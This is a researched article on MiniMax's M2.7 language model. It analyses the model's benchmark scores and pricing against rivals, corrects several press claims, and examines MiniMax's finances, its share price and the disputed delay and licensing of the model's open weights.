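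M2.7 improved most in office work. In GDPval-AA, models produce documents, slides and spreadsheets for 220 tasks from 44 occupations. An AI judge compares two models' work without knowing which model produced which. The results become Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often each model wins. M2.7 scored 1494 and M2.5 scored 1203, so M2.7 should win about 84% of comparisons between them. It should win about 34% against Opus 4.6, which scored 1606, and about 27% against GPT-5.4, which scored 1667.

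In its technical report, MiniMax gives M2.7's GDPval-AA result as 50.0, which is almost certainly the same Elo rating on another scale rather than a percentage of tasks solved. Subtracting 500 from the Elo ratings and dividing by 20 gives 49.7 for M2.7, 35.2 for M2.5, 55.3 for Opus 4.6 and 58.4 for GPT-5.4. MiniMax lists 50, 35, 55 and 58.

Artificial Analysis also found that M2.7 made up far fewer answers than M2.5. Its AA-Omniscience test consists of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Correct answers add to the score, wrong answers subtract from it, and declining leaves it unchanged. M2.7 scored +1 and M2.5 scored −40. The hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, fell from 89% for M2.5 to 34% for M2.7. The rate was 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

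These figures imply that both MiniMax models answered about 26 of every 100 questions correctly. On the other 74, M2.5 gave a wrong answer 66 times and M2.7 only 25 times, because M2.7 responded much more often that it didn't know. For someone using the model in an agent, this may matter more than a few points on a programming test, because an agent that invents a fact may base its later steps on it.

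M2.7 scored 11 points lower than M2.5 on τ²-Bench, where an agent serves simulated customers and has to follow a company's rules. It also wrote 55% more tokens to complete the index. On Humanity's Last Exam and two other tests, Artificial Analysis measured the same gains over M2.5 that MiniMax later reported. It measured smaller gains than MiniMax reported on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (3 points versus 4.6), and on a test of long documents (3 points versus 7).

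VentureBeat reported that M2.7 ranked 19th on BridgeBench, behind M2.5 in 12th place. The test, by the startup BridgeMind, has models turn plain-language requests into working code. ciw.news cited the result as evidence that MiniMax's self-improvement experiments don't help everywhere. However, VentureBeat gives no scores, and models seven places apart can have nearly the same score when many do about equally well.

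Kilo, which makes a programming agent, compared M2.7 with Opus 4.6 on three small code projects in *We Tested MiniMax M2.7 Against Claude Opus 4.6*. Both models found all 6 bugs and all 10 security flaws. Opus fixed them more thoroughly and wrote twice as many tests. Three projects are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that M2.7 was better at finding problems than at fixing them fully.

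A larger security test supports the same conclusion. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models copies of the disks of ten computers that the researchers had broken into. In one case the attacker guessed a password, installed a cryptocurrency miner, and set it to restart after a reboot. Each model also got a security product's alerts, but 60 to 70% of the attacker's actions had triggered none. The model had to work out what had happened and write a cleanup plan. Three AI judges graded the reports against 280 checkpoints.

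| Model | Finding the problems | Planning the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 78.0% | 54.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% |
| GLM-5 | 64.9% | 45.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.7% | 33.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 60.1% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8% | 31.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 52.4% | 32.9% |

M2.7 was 19th of the 23 models at finding problems and 17th at planning repairs. Several of the models above it were newer, but Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 were already available when M2.7 came out. M2.7 was 18 points behind Opus 4.6 here, compared with one point on SWE-Bench Pro. MiniMax had advertised M2.7's skill at the related task of diagnosing faults in live systems, and cited recovery times under three minutes in its own operations. M2.7 did improve on M2.5 by more than 7 points at both finding problems and planning repairs, and it matched or beat GPT-5.4, which had been far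 ahead of it on Terminal Bench 2.

Some caution is due because Wang and colleagues work partly at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested and did well, and because the judges came from the same American model families as many of the models they judged. Neither point obviously explains why M2.7 did worse than GLM-5.

### The mistaken score for Claude Opus 4.6

ciw.news also reported that M2.7 scored 78% on SWE-bench Verified, "outperforming Claude Opus 4.6's 55%". SWE-bench Verified is an older and easier relative of SWE-Bench Pro, with 500 problems. The figure for Opus is wrong. Anthropic measured 80.84%, averaged over 25 runs, so M2.7 would have been slightly behind Opus 4.6 instead of 23 points ahead.

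The 78% score for M2.7 on SWE-bench Verified is also doubtful. MiniMax gives no score on that benchmark in its M2.7 announcement or technical report. According to SemiAnalysis, it did publish a score of 80.2% for M2.5. If the 78% were right, M2.7 would have done slightly worse than the model it replaced.

Both numbers appear in a promotional article by WaveSpeed AI, which sells access to M2.7. The article gives no test conditions. ciw.news cites WaveSpeed AI for its price comparison, so it probably took the scores from there too.

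### What M2.7 cost beside Opus 4.6

MiniMax priced M2.7 the same as M2.5, at $0.30 per million input tokens, which the model reads, and $1.20 per million output tokens, which it writes. VentureBeat also lists subscriptions, starting at $10 a month for up to 1,500 requests every five hours.

ciw.news, following WaveSpeed AI, put M2.7 at roughly 1/50th of the price of Opus 4.6 for input and 1/60th for output. WaveSpeed AI had assumed that Opus 4.6 cost $15 and $75 per million tokens, the price of older Opus models. Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 at $5 and $25:

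- Input: $5 ÷ $0.30 = 16.7
- Output: $25 ÷ $1.20 = 20.8

The correct fractions are therefore about 1/17 and 1/21. Anthropic charges more for prompts over 200,000 tokens, but M2.7 can barely accept a prompt that long.

The cost of a finished job depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as the price per token. In Kilo's trial, M2.7 cost $0.27 and Opus 4.6 cost $3.67, a ratio of 13.6. ciw.news estimated that work costing $100 on Opus would cost about $2 on M2.7. It would cost $5 to $6 at list prices with equal token counts, and about $7 at the ratio Kilo observed. Even at $7, the saving is large, and for many companies it would easily make up for less thorough repairs.

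A third figure in the ciw.news article, an "effective blended cost" of $0.06 per million tokens, is also too low. An agent resends the same text to the model at every step, and providers charge less for text their servers have recently processed. Artificial Analysis calculates a blended price of $0.22 per million tokens for M2.7, assuming 70% repeated input, 20% new input and 10% output. New input and output account for $0.18 of that, which leaves $0.04 for the 700,000 tokens of repeated input, or about $0.06 per million. The article's figure is therefore the price of repeated input alone, and a real mix costs more because it includes new input and output.

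M2.7 was also cheaper than its Chinese competitors, though by a much smaller margin. Artificial Analysis paid $547 to run its index on GLM-5 and $371 on Kimi K2.5, compared with $176 on M2.7. But M2.7 cost 41% more to run than M2.5 had. The price per token had stayed the same, so the increase came from M2.7's longer answers.

### Where the scores stand in late 2026

Artificial Analysis now marks M2.7 as deprecated and suggests its successor, MiniMax-M3, instead. It has also replaced the tests behind its index, which is now at version 5.0.1 and has nine evaluations, including Terminal-Bench 4.0. M2.7's score of 50 from March is therefore not comparable with current scores.

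By June, M3 was well ahead of M2.7 on GDPval-AA. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated it at about 1670, 176 points higher and level with Claude Sonnet 4.6. M3's hallucination rate was down to 16.1%, partly because it attempted only 30.9% of the questions. It answered 15% correctly, fewer than M2.7.

The best American models have scored much higher than M2.7. Claude Mythos Preview scored 77.8% on SWE-Bench Pro and 82% on Terminal Bench 2, according to *Section 6: Capabilities*. By September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro (Morph, 2026), solving about 174 more of the public problems than M2.7 did. Claude Opus 5 scored 89.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revised version of the terminal test.

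The price gap has narrowed somewhat. M2.7 still costs $0.30 for input and $1.20 for output, while Anthropic charges $4 and $20 for Claude Opus 5.5, about 13 and 17 times as much.

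## The view that MiniMax was closing its models to make money

When MiniMax offered M2.7 only as a paid service, the obvious explanation was that it wanted to make more money, and ciw.news made this case in the most detail. On this view, free weights are a way to find customers. A little-known laboratory publishes a good model, and developers who would otherwise have gone to OpenAI or Anthropic try it. M2 attracted developers to MiniMax this way in late 2025. Once the laboratory has a reputation, free weights cost it money because people can use its best work without paying. MiniMax had also been publicly traded since January 2026, and ciw.news expected its shareholders to want revenue that competitors couldn't easily take away.

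VentureBeat was more cautious, calling M2.7 only "proprietary for now" and saying less about motives. MiniMax published the weights in April, so ciw.news was wrong about what the company would do, though it may have been right that MiniMax was under commercial pressure to withhold them. A company can lose sales by publishing a model and still decide that the publicity is worth it. How much it could lose depends on how companies make money from running models.

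### Who collects the fee for each token

Take a software firm whose agents use a billion tokens a month. Suppose that 700 million of these are repeated input, 200 million new input and 100 million output, the mix Artificial Analysis assumes when it compares prices. At MiniMax's prices for M2.7, the monthly bill comes to $222:

- Repeated input: 700 million tokens at $0.06 per million = $42
- New input: 200 million tokens at $0.30 per million = $60
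- Output: 100 million tokens at $1.20 per million = $120

As long as only MiniMax has the weights, it receives the whole $222, minus any commission for a marketplace such as OpenRouter. Some of that pays for chips and electricity. According to TMTPost's *写在MiniMax解禁日，集齐了「大行、赛道、产品」三大拐点* (2026), an enthusiastic column about MiniMax's shares, M2.7 eventually reached an inference margin of more than 40%, meaning that running the model cost less than 60% of what customers paid. At exactly 40%, MiniMax would spend $133 running the model for this customer and keep $89 towards salaries, research and training the next model.

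If MiniMax publishes the weights under a permissive licence, a hosting provider can download the files and run them, also for $133. It did not pay for the training, so it can charge $160 and still make $27. The software firm can then save $62 a month by changing an address in its settings, and MiniMax gets nothing. MiniMax can match the price, but then it keeps $27 instead of $89. Another host may offer $150, and so on, until the price is close to the cost of running the model and customers are paying almost nothing towards the training.

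MiniMax's adjusted net loss for 2025, which leaves out certain accounting items, was $250.9 million. To cover that loss, the company would need about 235,000 customers paying $89 a month for a full year, or more than three times as many paying $27 a month.

Real hosts may not match MiniMax's costs, since its engineers know the model best. The published files also seem to lack the modules that predict several tokens ahead, so a host may need more computing time for each token. A company can also publish weights without giving up the fee. MiniMax's April licence requires its written permission for commercial use, including selling access to M2.7. If hosts obey the licence, it protects much of the income that ciw.news thought MiniMax was protecting by withholding the files.

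Withholding the files protects MiniMax less than the example suggests. A customer who finds M2.7 too expensive can switch to another model, and ciw.news itself pointed out that this was easy. GLM-5, which any host could sell, was about as good. MiniMax still had some room to charge more, because GLM-5 had cost Artificial Analysis about three times as much to test as M2.7.

MiniMax charged the same price per token for M2.7 as for M2.5, which other companies were free to host. If MiniMax withheld the weights to earn more, it must have been hoping for more customers rather than a higher price.

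### Whether other Chinese companies were closing too

Every laboratory that publishes weights faces the same financial pressure, so if that pressure was strong, others should have closed their models too. VentureBeat mentioned Zhipu's closed GLM-5 Turbo and rumours that Alibaba's Qwen team would turn to closed models after senior people left. ciw.news repeated both examples from VentureBeat. It also named DeepSeek as a "notable holdout" that still published its models, and concluded that only some companies were changing course.

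GLM-5 Turbo was probably not Zhipu's flagship, although VentureBeat counted it among the "cutting-edge" models. "Turbo" usually means a faster version of an existing model, and anyone could already download GLM-5. In the week before MiniMax released M2.7, Zhipu also published the weights of GLM-5.1, which CnTechPost calls its flagship. Giving away the main model while keeping a fast version for paying customers is a compromise in which the free model attracts developers and some of them pay for speed.

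The evidence about Qwen was even weaker, since it consisted of rumours about plans. Unlike MiniMax, Alibaba rents out computers, so it can earn money when customers run any open model on its servers. In the example above, Alibaba could be the host that makes $27.

Zhipu doesn't fit the theory. It listed in Hong Kong one day before MiniMax, had much the same kind of investors, and still published its flagship. DeepSeek at first seems to fit, because it has no public shareholders to satisfy. By mid-April, both listed companies that ciw.news had described as closing had released the weights of their main models. ciw.news had generalised from two releases that were only a few weeks old, and it published its article days before the counter-evidence appeared.

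### Revenue and losses

MiniMax needed money. The table gives its results in millions of US dollars, mostly from three filings: MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* (2026) and the *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The adjusted losses come from a MiniMax press release and from Quartr's *MiniMax Group (100) H1 2026 earnings summary* (2026). Gross profit is revenue minus the direct costs of providing the service, without subtracting research costs.

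| Period | Revenue | Gross profit | Gross margin | Net loss | Adjusted net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3.5 | −0.9 | −25% | 269.2 (before tax) | – |
| 2024 | 30.5 | 3.7 | 12.2% | 465.2 | 244.2 |
| 2025 | 79.0 | 20.1 | 25.4% | 1,871.6 | 250.9 |
| First half of 2025 | 30.4 | 3.7 | 12.1% | about 402 | – |
| First half of 2026 | 116.6 | 20.8 | 17.9% | 358.0 | 293.0 |

MiniMax reported a loss of almost $1.9 billion for 2025, but its adjusted loss was $1.6 billion smaller. Most of the difference is probably the rising value of shares that early investors held before the listing, which accounting rules can count as a loss although no money leaves the company. The adjusted loss better reflects what MiniMax was spending, and it was larger in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

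Selling tokens was still a small part of MiniMax's business when M2.7 came out. According to TMTPost's summary of Bank of America research, consumer products brought in 70% of revenue in 2025, which leaves about $24 million for everything else, including the API. Hosting providers running M2.5 could compete for API customers, but not for users of consumer products such as Talkie and Hailuo.

But the small part may have been the profitable one. ciw.news, citing the news site TechNode, reported a gross margin of 69.4% for the first nine months of 2025. This can't be the margin of the whole company. MiniMax made $3.7 million of gross profit on $30.4 million of revenue in the first half of that year. Even with no direct costs in the third quarter, it would have needed at least $57 million of revenue that quarter to reach 69.4% over the nine months, and the entire second half brought in only $48.6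 million.

The figure may instead be the margin on API and business sales alone. If that margin held for the full year, those sales produced about $16 million of the company's $20 million gross profit. MiniMax would then have had a good reason to keep competing hosts from offering its newest model, and a better one than ciw.news gave. According to Bank of America, the company was also giving business customers and the API higher priority in 2026, so it had more to lose from competing hosts than before.

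Sales nevertheless grew quickly while the weights were public. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was 283% higher than a year earlier and exceeded the total for 2025. From January to May, the newest M2 model was unavailable for download for less than four weeks. *Chinas MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half*, in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, attributed the growth to demand for cheaper Chinese models based on open source. Free weights may therefore have helped MiniMax find paying customers when, according to ciw.news, it no longer needed such help.

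MiniMax's gross margin was 34% in the second half of 2025, calculated by subtracting first-half figures from full-year figures, and about half that in the first half of 2026. Competition from hosts could have caused the drop, but so could the company's own low prices, higher computing costs or a different mix of products.

A headline from August, listed beside Caixin's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026), puts MiniMax's annualised revenue that month at $800 million. Companies usually calculate this figure by multiplying a month's recurring revenue by twelve, which would mean $67 million in August. The monthly average from January to June was $19 million. Either revenue grew sharply over the summer or the two figures count different things.

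Alibaba is a more concrete test of the hosting argument, because its cloud division has the chips and engineers to run published models itself. In the first half of 2026, the division paid MiniMax $501,704 for API access, 0.4% of MiniMax's revenue, according to MiniMax's *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026). In August, the two companies agreed to raise the ceiling on these payments from $0.65 million to $7.5 million for 2026, and from $1.5 million to $33 million for 2028. They expected, among other things, to build MiniMax's text models into Alibaba's software.

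So Alibaba planned to buy much more from MiniMax four months after the M2.7 weights came out. This evidence is limited because the ceiling doesn't commit Alibaba to buying that much, the agreement also covers speech models, and Alibaba owns shares in MiniMax. But a large company may well prefer to pay a model's maker for a working service rather than set one up itself to save a little money.

Stock-exchange rules did not force MiniMax to find more revenue either. On 13 March, five days before it launched M2.7, MiniMax announced in a filing, *The Stock Exchange's Approval of the Company as a Commercial Company*, that it had outgrown the category for technology companies with little revenue.

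Investors paid for far more of MiniMax's work in 2026 than API customers did. In July the company sold 35.6 million new shares at HK$268 each and issued HK$6.5 billion of convertible bonds. Together these raised about HK$16 billion ($2 billion), roughly twelve times its revenue over the twelve months to June. If investors had strongly preferred closed models, that would have put far more pressure on MiniMax than competition from other companies hosting its models.

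### The share price before and after M2.7

ciw.news put the rise in MiniMax's shares since the listing at roughly 475%. The sum is simple. The issue price was HK$165 and the price in early April was about HK$949.50, a gain of HK$784.50, and 784.50 ÷ 165 = 4.75. The article presented this rise together with the switch to a closed model, and readers could easily have concluded that investors were rewarding the switch.

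MiniMax's shares had risen before it withheld M2.7's weights. Bloomberg's *MiniMax shares surge 25% in HK* (2026) reported on 16 February that they had at least quadrupled since the listing. MiniMax had announced M2.5 four days earlier and published its weights within a day. *MiniMax’s Stock Jumps After Chinese AI Startup's Annual Revenue More Than Doubles* (Liu, 2026) reported that the shares closed at HK$821 on 3 March, after the company published its 2025 results.

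A week later MiniMax's shares closed at HK$1,220, after rising more than 20% on each of two successive days. Jiemian's *MiniMax shares surge as OpenClaw boom fuels AI rally* attributed part of the rise to OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent program that had become very popular. OpenClaw needs a language model to work, and MiniMax's were among those it supported from the start. Investors apparently expected its users to buy a lot of tokens.

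| Date in 2026 | Price (HK$) | Compared with issue price | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | 345 | +109% | close on the first day |
| 3 March | 821 | +398% | after the 2025 results |
| 10 March | 1,220 | +639% | OpenClaw rally |
| Early April | 949.50 | +475% | M2.7 available only as a service |
| 14 July | 268 | +62% | price of the new shares |
| 22 October | 159.10 | −4% | lowest price that day |
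| 25 November | 87.40 | −47% | record low |
| 3 December | 132.60 | −20% | rumours about the M4 model |
| 4 December | about 155 | −6% | after the announcement of M4 |

By 10 March, eight days before M2.7's release, the gain was thus already larger than the one ciw.news reported. The shares reached a record of HK$1,330 later that month, but this was only 9% above the 10 March close. Even if the record came after the closed release, the release can explain very little of the rise. By early April, with the weights still unavailable, the shares were 22% below the 10 March close.

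There is no sign that the April release hurt MiniMax's shares much. Securities Times' *MiniMax股价冲高回落，新一代大模型M4完成国产芯片推理部署* describes a long decline from their March record that sped up from 1 June, when MiniMax released its next flagship, M3. Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.1, then its best model, in April, and its shares still reached a record of HK$2,980 in June.

The share price is a poor measure of investors' opinions. According to TMTPost, less than 6% of MiniMax's shares could be traded until July, because agreements made at the listing prevented the other owners from selling. When few shares are for sale, a moderate number of eager buyers can raise the price a lot.

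Investors were paying for growth that had hardly begun. ciw.news gave MiniMax's market value as HK$294 billion. At HK$7.85 to the dollar, this is $37.4 billion, or 474 times its 2025 revenue. (The article's figure of more than 480 comes from rounding up to $38 billion.) No plausible fee from hosting providers could justify that price. Investors must have expected MiniMax to become many times larger, and they could have expected this whether its models were open or closed.

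### The fall below the issue price

On 22 October MiniMax's shares fell below HK$165, erasing their gain since the listing. They had lost 88% since March, as Securities Times' *上市涨幅归“0”，MINIMAX，自高点大跌88%* (2026) reported, and the company's market value had shrunk from more than HK$400 billion to HK$56.8 billion.

ifeng's *MiniMax股价跌破IPO发行价，回吐自1月上市以来全部涨幅* (2026) gave competition as the main reason. Rivals in China kept bringing out cheap new models, while OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices sharply. MiniMax had difficulty turning its technology into income, and its costs were high. In June it halved the price of M3, and the shares dropped. A new model on 19 October failed to impress investors.

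The end of selling restrictions on almost 146 million shares on 9 July added to the trouble. That was about ten times as many shares as had been on the market before. Many owners, including Alibaba and the founders, promised not to sell, but the price still swung between HK$312.60 and HK$397.40 that day. Securities Times also mentions growing losses and a shortage of computing power.

Much of the fall had nothing to do with MiniMax in particular. Zhipu's shares fell by 85% between June and 22 October. According to China Money Network's *China Market Weakness Puts Hong Kong’s Biggest Stock Listings Underwater* (2026), eight of Hong Kong's ten largest new listings of the year were below their issue prices at the end of November. But the city's main share index had lost 11.5% since January, so the general market accounts for only a small part of an 88% fall. Investors had lost more enthusiasm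 for AI companies than for others.

Neither ifeng nor Securities Times blames the free weights. Their reports give the commercial argument some indirect support, because cheap models from Chinese rivals pushed prices down and many of those models were open. But MiniMax could have done little about that by closing its own models, since customers would still have had the rivals' models at the same low prices.

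MiniMax's share price reached its low of HK$87.40 on 25 November. The price of HK$132.60 on 3 December, which is sometimes taken for the low, followed a rise of more than 19% that day, as Liu (2026) reported in *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4*. At HK$132.60 the company was worth HK$46.7 billion (about $6 billion), or 36 times its revenue over the twelve months to June, compared with 474 times in April. Its market value had fallen by 84% since April, while its yearly revenue had doubled.

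Rumours of a new model set off the rise in the shares on 3 December. In now Finance's *【港股今日睇】ＭＩＮＩＭＡＸ否極泰來？*, an investment director at Blue Water Capital said the shares had become so cheap that a little good news was enough to make short sellers buy them back and take their profits. He saw no clear improvement in the business.

MiniMax announced the model, M4, that evening. The next morning its shares were up almost 48% at one point, to about HK$196, well above the issue price, but they closed only 17% higher, according to Yicai's *港股收盘丨恒指跌1.17% MINIMAX-W收涨超17%* (2026). Caixin linked the excitement to computing power. Investors had worried that Chinese laboratories could not get enough chips, and MiniMax had adapted M4 to run on chips from Huawei and Alibaba. The shares rose even though the company had said it would publish M4's weights within weeks.

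## The view that the weights were only delayed

MiniMax may have intended from the start to publish M2.7's weights, as it did with M4, and not said so. In that case, it only delayed the release for a few weeks while it sold access, and ciw.news mistook the delay for a change of policy.

Some people who followed Chinese models closely assumed from the start that the weights would be released. AINews (2026), Latent Space's news digest, called M2.7 "a nice bright spot in Chinese Open Models" in its issue for 18 and 19 March. The same issue described MiMo-V2-Pro, a model from the phone maker Xiaomi, as available only through an API. Nobody could download M2.7 either, so the writers apparently expected its weights to be released. On r/LocalLLaMA, one user was already worried that M2.7 would lose too much quality when compressed, which matters only to someone who has the weights.

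MiniMax encouraged the assumption that the weights were only delayed by ranking M2.7 "among open-source models" in its announcement. That wording would be odd for a model the company had firmly decided to close, although it could also have been careless marketing.

### The promise of 22 March

elizaOS summarised the X post by Skyler Miao, MiniMax's head of engineering, as "MiniMax M2.7 open weights in ~2 weeks". It added that an updated version of the model worked noticeably better in the agent program OpenClaw. This suggests an ordinary reason for the wait, namely that MiniMax was still improving M2.7 and wanted to publish the better version.

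Miao was a credible source. When M2 came out in October 2025, Miao had publicly explained some of the background to its API, and the programmer Simon Willison quoted the explanation on his blog. Still, the post was one employee's estimate, and others made it sound firmer as they repeated it. Elsewhere in the same digest, elizaOS wrote that MiniMax itself had announced the release. gentic.news' *Minimax to Release Open Weights in Two Weeks, Highlighting Chinese Startup Momentum* (2026), an article labelled as AI-generated, took the news from another X user, changed "about two weeks" to "within two weeks", and did not identify the model. AI Productivity reported that MiniMax had confirmed an open release, and speculated that M2.7 might get a permissive licence like those of its predecessors.

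The later ciw.news article left out both Miao's post and Alibaba's confirmation, from the same weekend, that it would continue to publish its Qwen and Wan models. The *r/LocalLLaMA Daily Update (24h, 2026-03-23 JST)* listed that confirmation directly below the item on M2.7. The rumours about Qwen that ciw.news repeated were therefore as out of date as its account of M2.7.

ciw.news had good reason to be sceptical, since a post on X commits a company to very little. But it could have reported the promise and explained its doubts. Instead it told businesses that they had no option to host M2.7 themselves and should expect their risk committees to look closely at this. A business deciding in early April whether to drop MiniMax would have wanted to know that the files might arrive within days.

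Such a business would still have needed MiniMax's permission to use the files, so the warning about depending on the company remained largely valid.

### Three weeks instead of two

The two weeks ended on 5 April without a release. AI Productivity was annoyed, partly because some other laboratories had announced open releases and then required users to apply for access, or had left an empty page online and kept the files private. Users who remembered those cases had little reason to assume that M2.7 was merely late.

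MiniMax released the weights on 12 April, a week late, having uploaded the files about three days earlier. A week is a short delay for a date that Miao had given only approximately, and software companies often miss such dates by more. The delay looked suspicious because it came without an explanation.

One possible explanation for the delay is that the improved version elizaOS mentioned took longer than expected. If so, the published model should do better on OpenClaw tasks than the one MiniMax launched in March. In its March announcement, MiniMax reported a score of 62.7% on MM Claw, its own test based on such tasks. According to SemiAnalysis, the company's later documentation for M2.7 gives the same score, so its published results show no sign of the improvement. MiniMax may not have repeated the test, or it may have published the original version.

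Preparing other companies for the release could also have taken time. Liao's *Inside MiniMax's Global AI Platform Experiment* lists eight that had M2.7 working on the first day: NVIDIA, Together AI, Huawei, Moore Threads, the Chinese chip makers MetaX and Kunlunxin, the hosting provider Fireworks, and Ollama, whose software runs models on personal computers. All eight are unlikely to have done this within hours without notice, so MiniMax must have decided to publish at least a little earlier. But it could have told them only a few days before 12 April, so the first-day support doesn't show that it had planned the release since March.

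MiniMax may also have wanted a few weeks in which people could use M2.7 only through its own service or a partner's. Demand was high after the launch, so this period was probably valuable. If so, the commercial explanation and the delay explanation are both partly right, because MiniMax would have withheld the weights to make money, but only while the model was new.

### M2.5 took a day

When MiniMax launched M2.5 in February, ARY News' *MiniMax unveils M2.5 model to rival Anthropic, OpenAI* reported that the company intended to release the weights. The plan to release M2.7's weights became public only four days after that model's launch, when an employee mentioned it on X.

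The weights for M2.5 came almost immediately after its announcement. When MiniMax announced the model on 12 February, commenters on r/LocalLLaMA were still looking forward to the files. The licence text preserved in ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax Model License M2.5* gives 13 February as the release date. Latent Space's *Why OpenAI Should Build Slack*, whose news section covers 12 and 13 February, mentions a user running M2.5 on a Mac with 512 gigabytes of memory, at about 40 tokens per second and with a peak memory use of 186 gigabytes.

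| | M2.5 | M2.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 12 February | 18 March |
| First public word on the weights | at launch | 22 March, from Miao |
| Weights available to the public | by 13 February | 12 April |
| Wait | a day at most | 25 days |

Two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, supported M2.5 on the day of its release, so MiniMax must have arranged that support before it announced the model. M2.7 has the same architecture and needed even less preparation, so the 25-day wait for its weights was more likely due to a decision than to an engineering problem.

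### Lee's account of the dispute

Ryan Lee, MiniMax's head of developer relations, gave the best evidence against a simple delay. After the release, users complained about the licence in a discussion on MiniMax's Hugging Face page. Lee defended the terms there and said there had been "real internal disagreement over whether this project should be open-sourced at all". He wrote that he had pushed hard for the release, and that the weights, model card and licence were "the best outcome I could get".

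Lee had taken part in the dispute, so he knew about it directly. But he was also trying to calm angry people, and his story helped by making him their ally against unnamed colleagues. Negotiators often say that others in their office are much tougher, whether or not it is true. Lee also warned that a backlash would make it very hard for him to argue for the next open release, because his opponents would point to the discussion as proof that they had been right.

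There are still good reasons to believe Lee. MiniMax had built its reputation among developers on open models, and it was now a listed company with investors reading about it, so telling the public that some of his colleagues had wanted to keep the model closed did not help the company. If he had only wanted to defend the licence, he could have talked about the costs of training, or about the badly run copies of MiniMax's models that he had complained about on X. He also admitted that MiniMax had been wrong to call the terms a "modified MIT license".

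He did not say who opposed the release, why, or when the argument took place. He also did not say that MiniMax had ever decided to keep M2.7 closed, only that some people wanted to. He may have exaggerated his own importance, since Miao had publicly promised the weights three weeks earlier and was presumably also in favour.

Some users thanked Lee for his openness. Others found it worrying, and one objected to relying on "promises from one person in the company" who might lack the authority to make them. The objection applies equally to Miao's post in March. If MiniMax was divided, Miao, the head of engineering, may have been describing what one side hoped for. He may have posted the date to make it harder for the other side to back out, though there is no direct evidence of this.

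### Delay, reversal or compromise

Three main explanations fit the events. MiniMax may have already intended on 18 March to publish the weights a few weeks later (a planned delay). It may have decided to withhold them, then changed its mind under pressure from developers or competitors (a reversal). Or people inside the company may have disagreed about publishing the weights at all and settled on releasing them with restrictions (a compromise). The table shows what we would expect to see if each explanation were true.

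| | Planned delay | Reversal | Compromise | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch announcement | mentions later weights, as with M2.5 | presents the model as closed | avoids the subject | no mention of weights, but a ranking "among open-source models" |
| First promise | early, from the company | after strong outside pressure | from someone who favours release | after four days, from the head of engineering |
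| Licence | much like M2.5's | generous, to win users back | stricter than before | no commercial use without permission |
| Opinion inside MiniMax | broad agreement | a change of mind | a lasting split | "real internal disagreement", according to Lee |

A reversal fits the evidence worst, because MiniMax would have had to adopt a closed policy, come under pressure and give in within four days of the launch. During that time its service was attracting more users than it could handle, and its shares reached a record high the same month. Zhipu's release of the GLM-5.1 weights in April may have encouraged MiniMax to stop waiting, but it cannot have caused a promise made in March. A company trying to win back disappointed developers is also unlikely to have chosen a licence that disappointed them again.

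A planned delay explains the early promise well. MiniMax also announced M3 and M4 before publishing their weights, which gives this view some support. But a company may do something once for other reasons and then make it a habit. The view also has to explain why MiniMax didn't mention later weights at launch, when one sentence would have reassured developers with no downside. It had included such a statement for M2.5 only five weeks before. The simplest explanation is that nobody could promise anything yet.

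The licence is also evidence of a compromise. A user in the Hugging Face discussion linked to a version from six hours before the public release and called it "so much more reasonable". Another replied that this version had serious faults of its own and that MiniMax had never applied it. Even so, the company was evidently still changing the terms on the last day, when the files had been on Hugging Face for about three days. NVIDIA's page for MiniMax M2.7 lists a "Modified MIT License", the name that Lee dropped after users objected. If MiniMax had planned the release since March, it would have had more than three weeks to settle the terms and the name. Late changes are easier to understand if people were still arguing, although a slow legal department could also have caused them.

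The most likely explanation is therefore a compromise in which supporters of an open release got the weights published and opponents kept control over commercial use. This argument relies heavily on what Lee said, but the missing statement at launch and the unfinished licence independently support it.

The compromise could have included a delay. If the two sides agreed around 22 March to publish the weights after a few weeks of exclusive sales, Miao was announcing a real plan and only the licence remained to be settled. If they were still arguing in April, the dispute probably caused the missed date. MiniMax has not said when it made the decision.

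## The dispute over whether the release was open source

If the release was a compromise, the people at MiniMax who had opposed it got most of what they wanted in the licence. Users objected within hours. Hugging Face lists at least three discussions of the M2.7 licence, with 82 comments in all. The user who started the longest, which has 56 comments, called MiniMax liars in the title for using the words "open source", although several of the comments are from a customer trying to get a refund. Users also argued about what the terms allow, which matters more than the label to anyone planning to use the model.

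### From the MIT licence to a ban on commercial use

Before M2.7, MiniMax had already annoyed at least one supporter over licensing. MiniMax's *update README* shows that M2's model card originally named the MIT licence, which requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. MiniMax later changed the label to "modified-mit" in an edit called *Update LICENSE*. In *YES!!*, a user called CyborgPaloma, who had thanked the company for the MIT licence, came back to complain that it had switched "after the fact without saying anything".

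The modification was probably the same as the one in a draft license for M2.7. ScanCode LicenseDB preserves that draft, from an earlier version of the model's GitHub repository, as *MiniMax MIT Variant 2025*. The draft is the standard MIT text plus a condition that commercial products prominently display the name "MiniMax M2.7" on their user interface. It has a 2025 copyright date, so MiniMax most likely reused M2's text and changed the name.

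M2.5's terms were less clear, because two documents with different terms seem to have covered the same weights. Its model card also named a modified MIT licence, but SemiAnalysis points out that the repository contained a second document, the "MiniMax Model License". The copy in ScanCode LicenseDB expressly covers the trained weights and reuses definitions from the licence of MiniMax's older MiniMax-01 models. It allows commercial use but prohibits nine kinds of use, none of which the MIT licence mentions.

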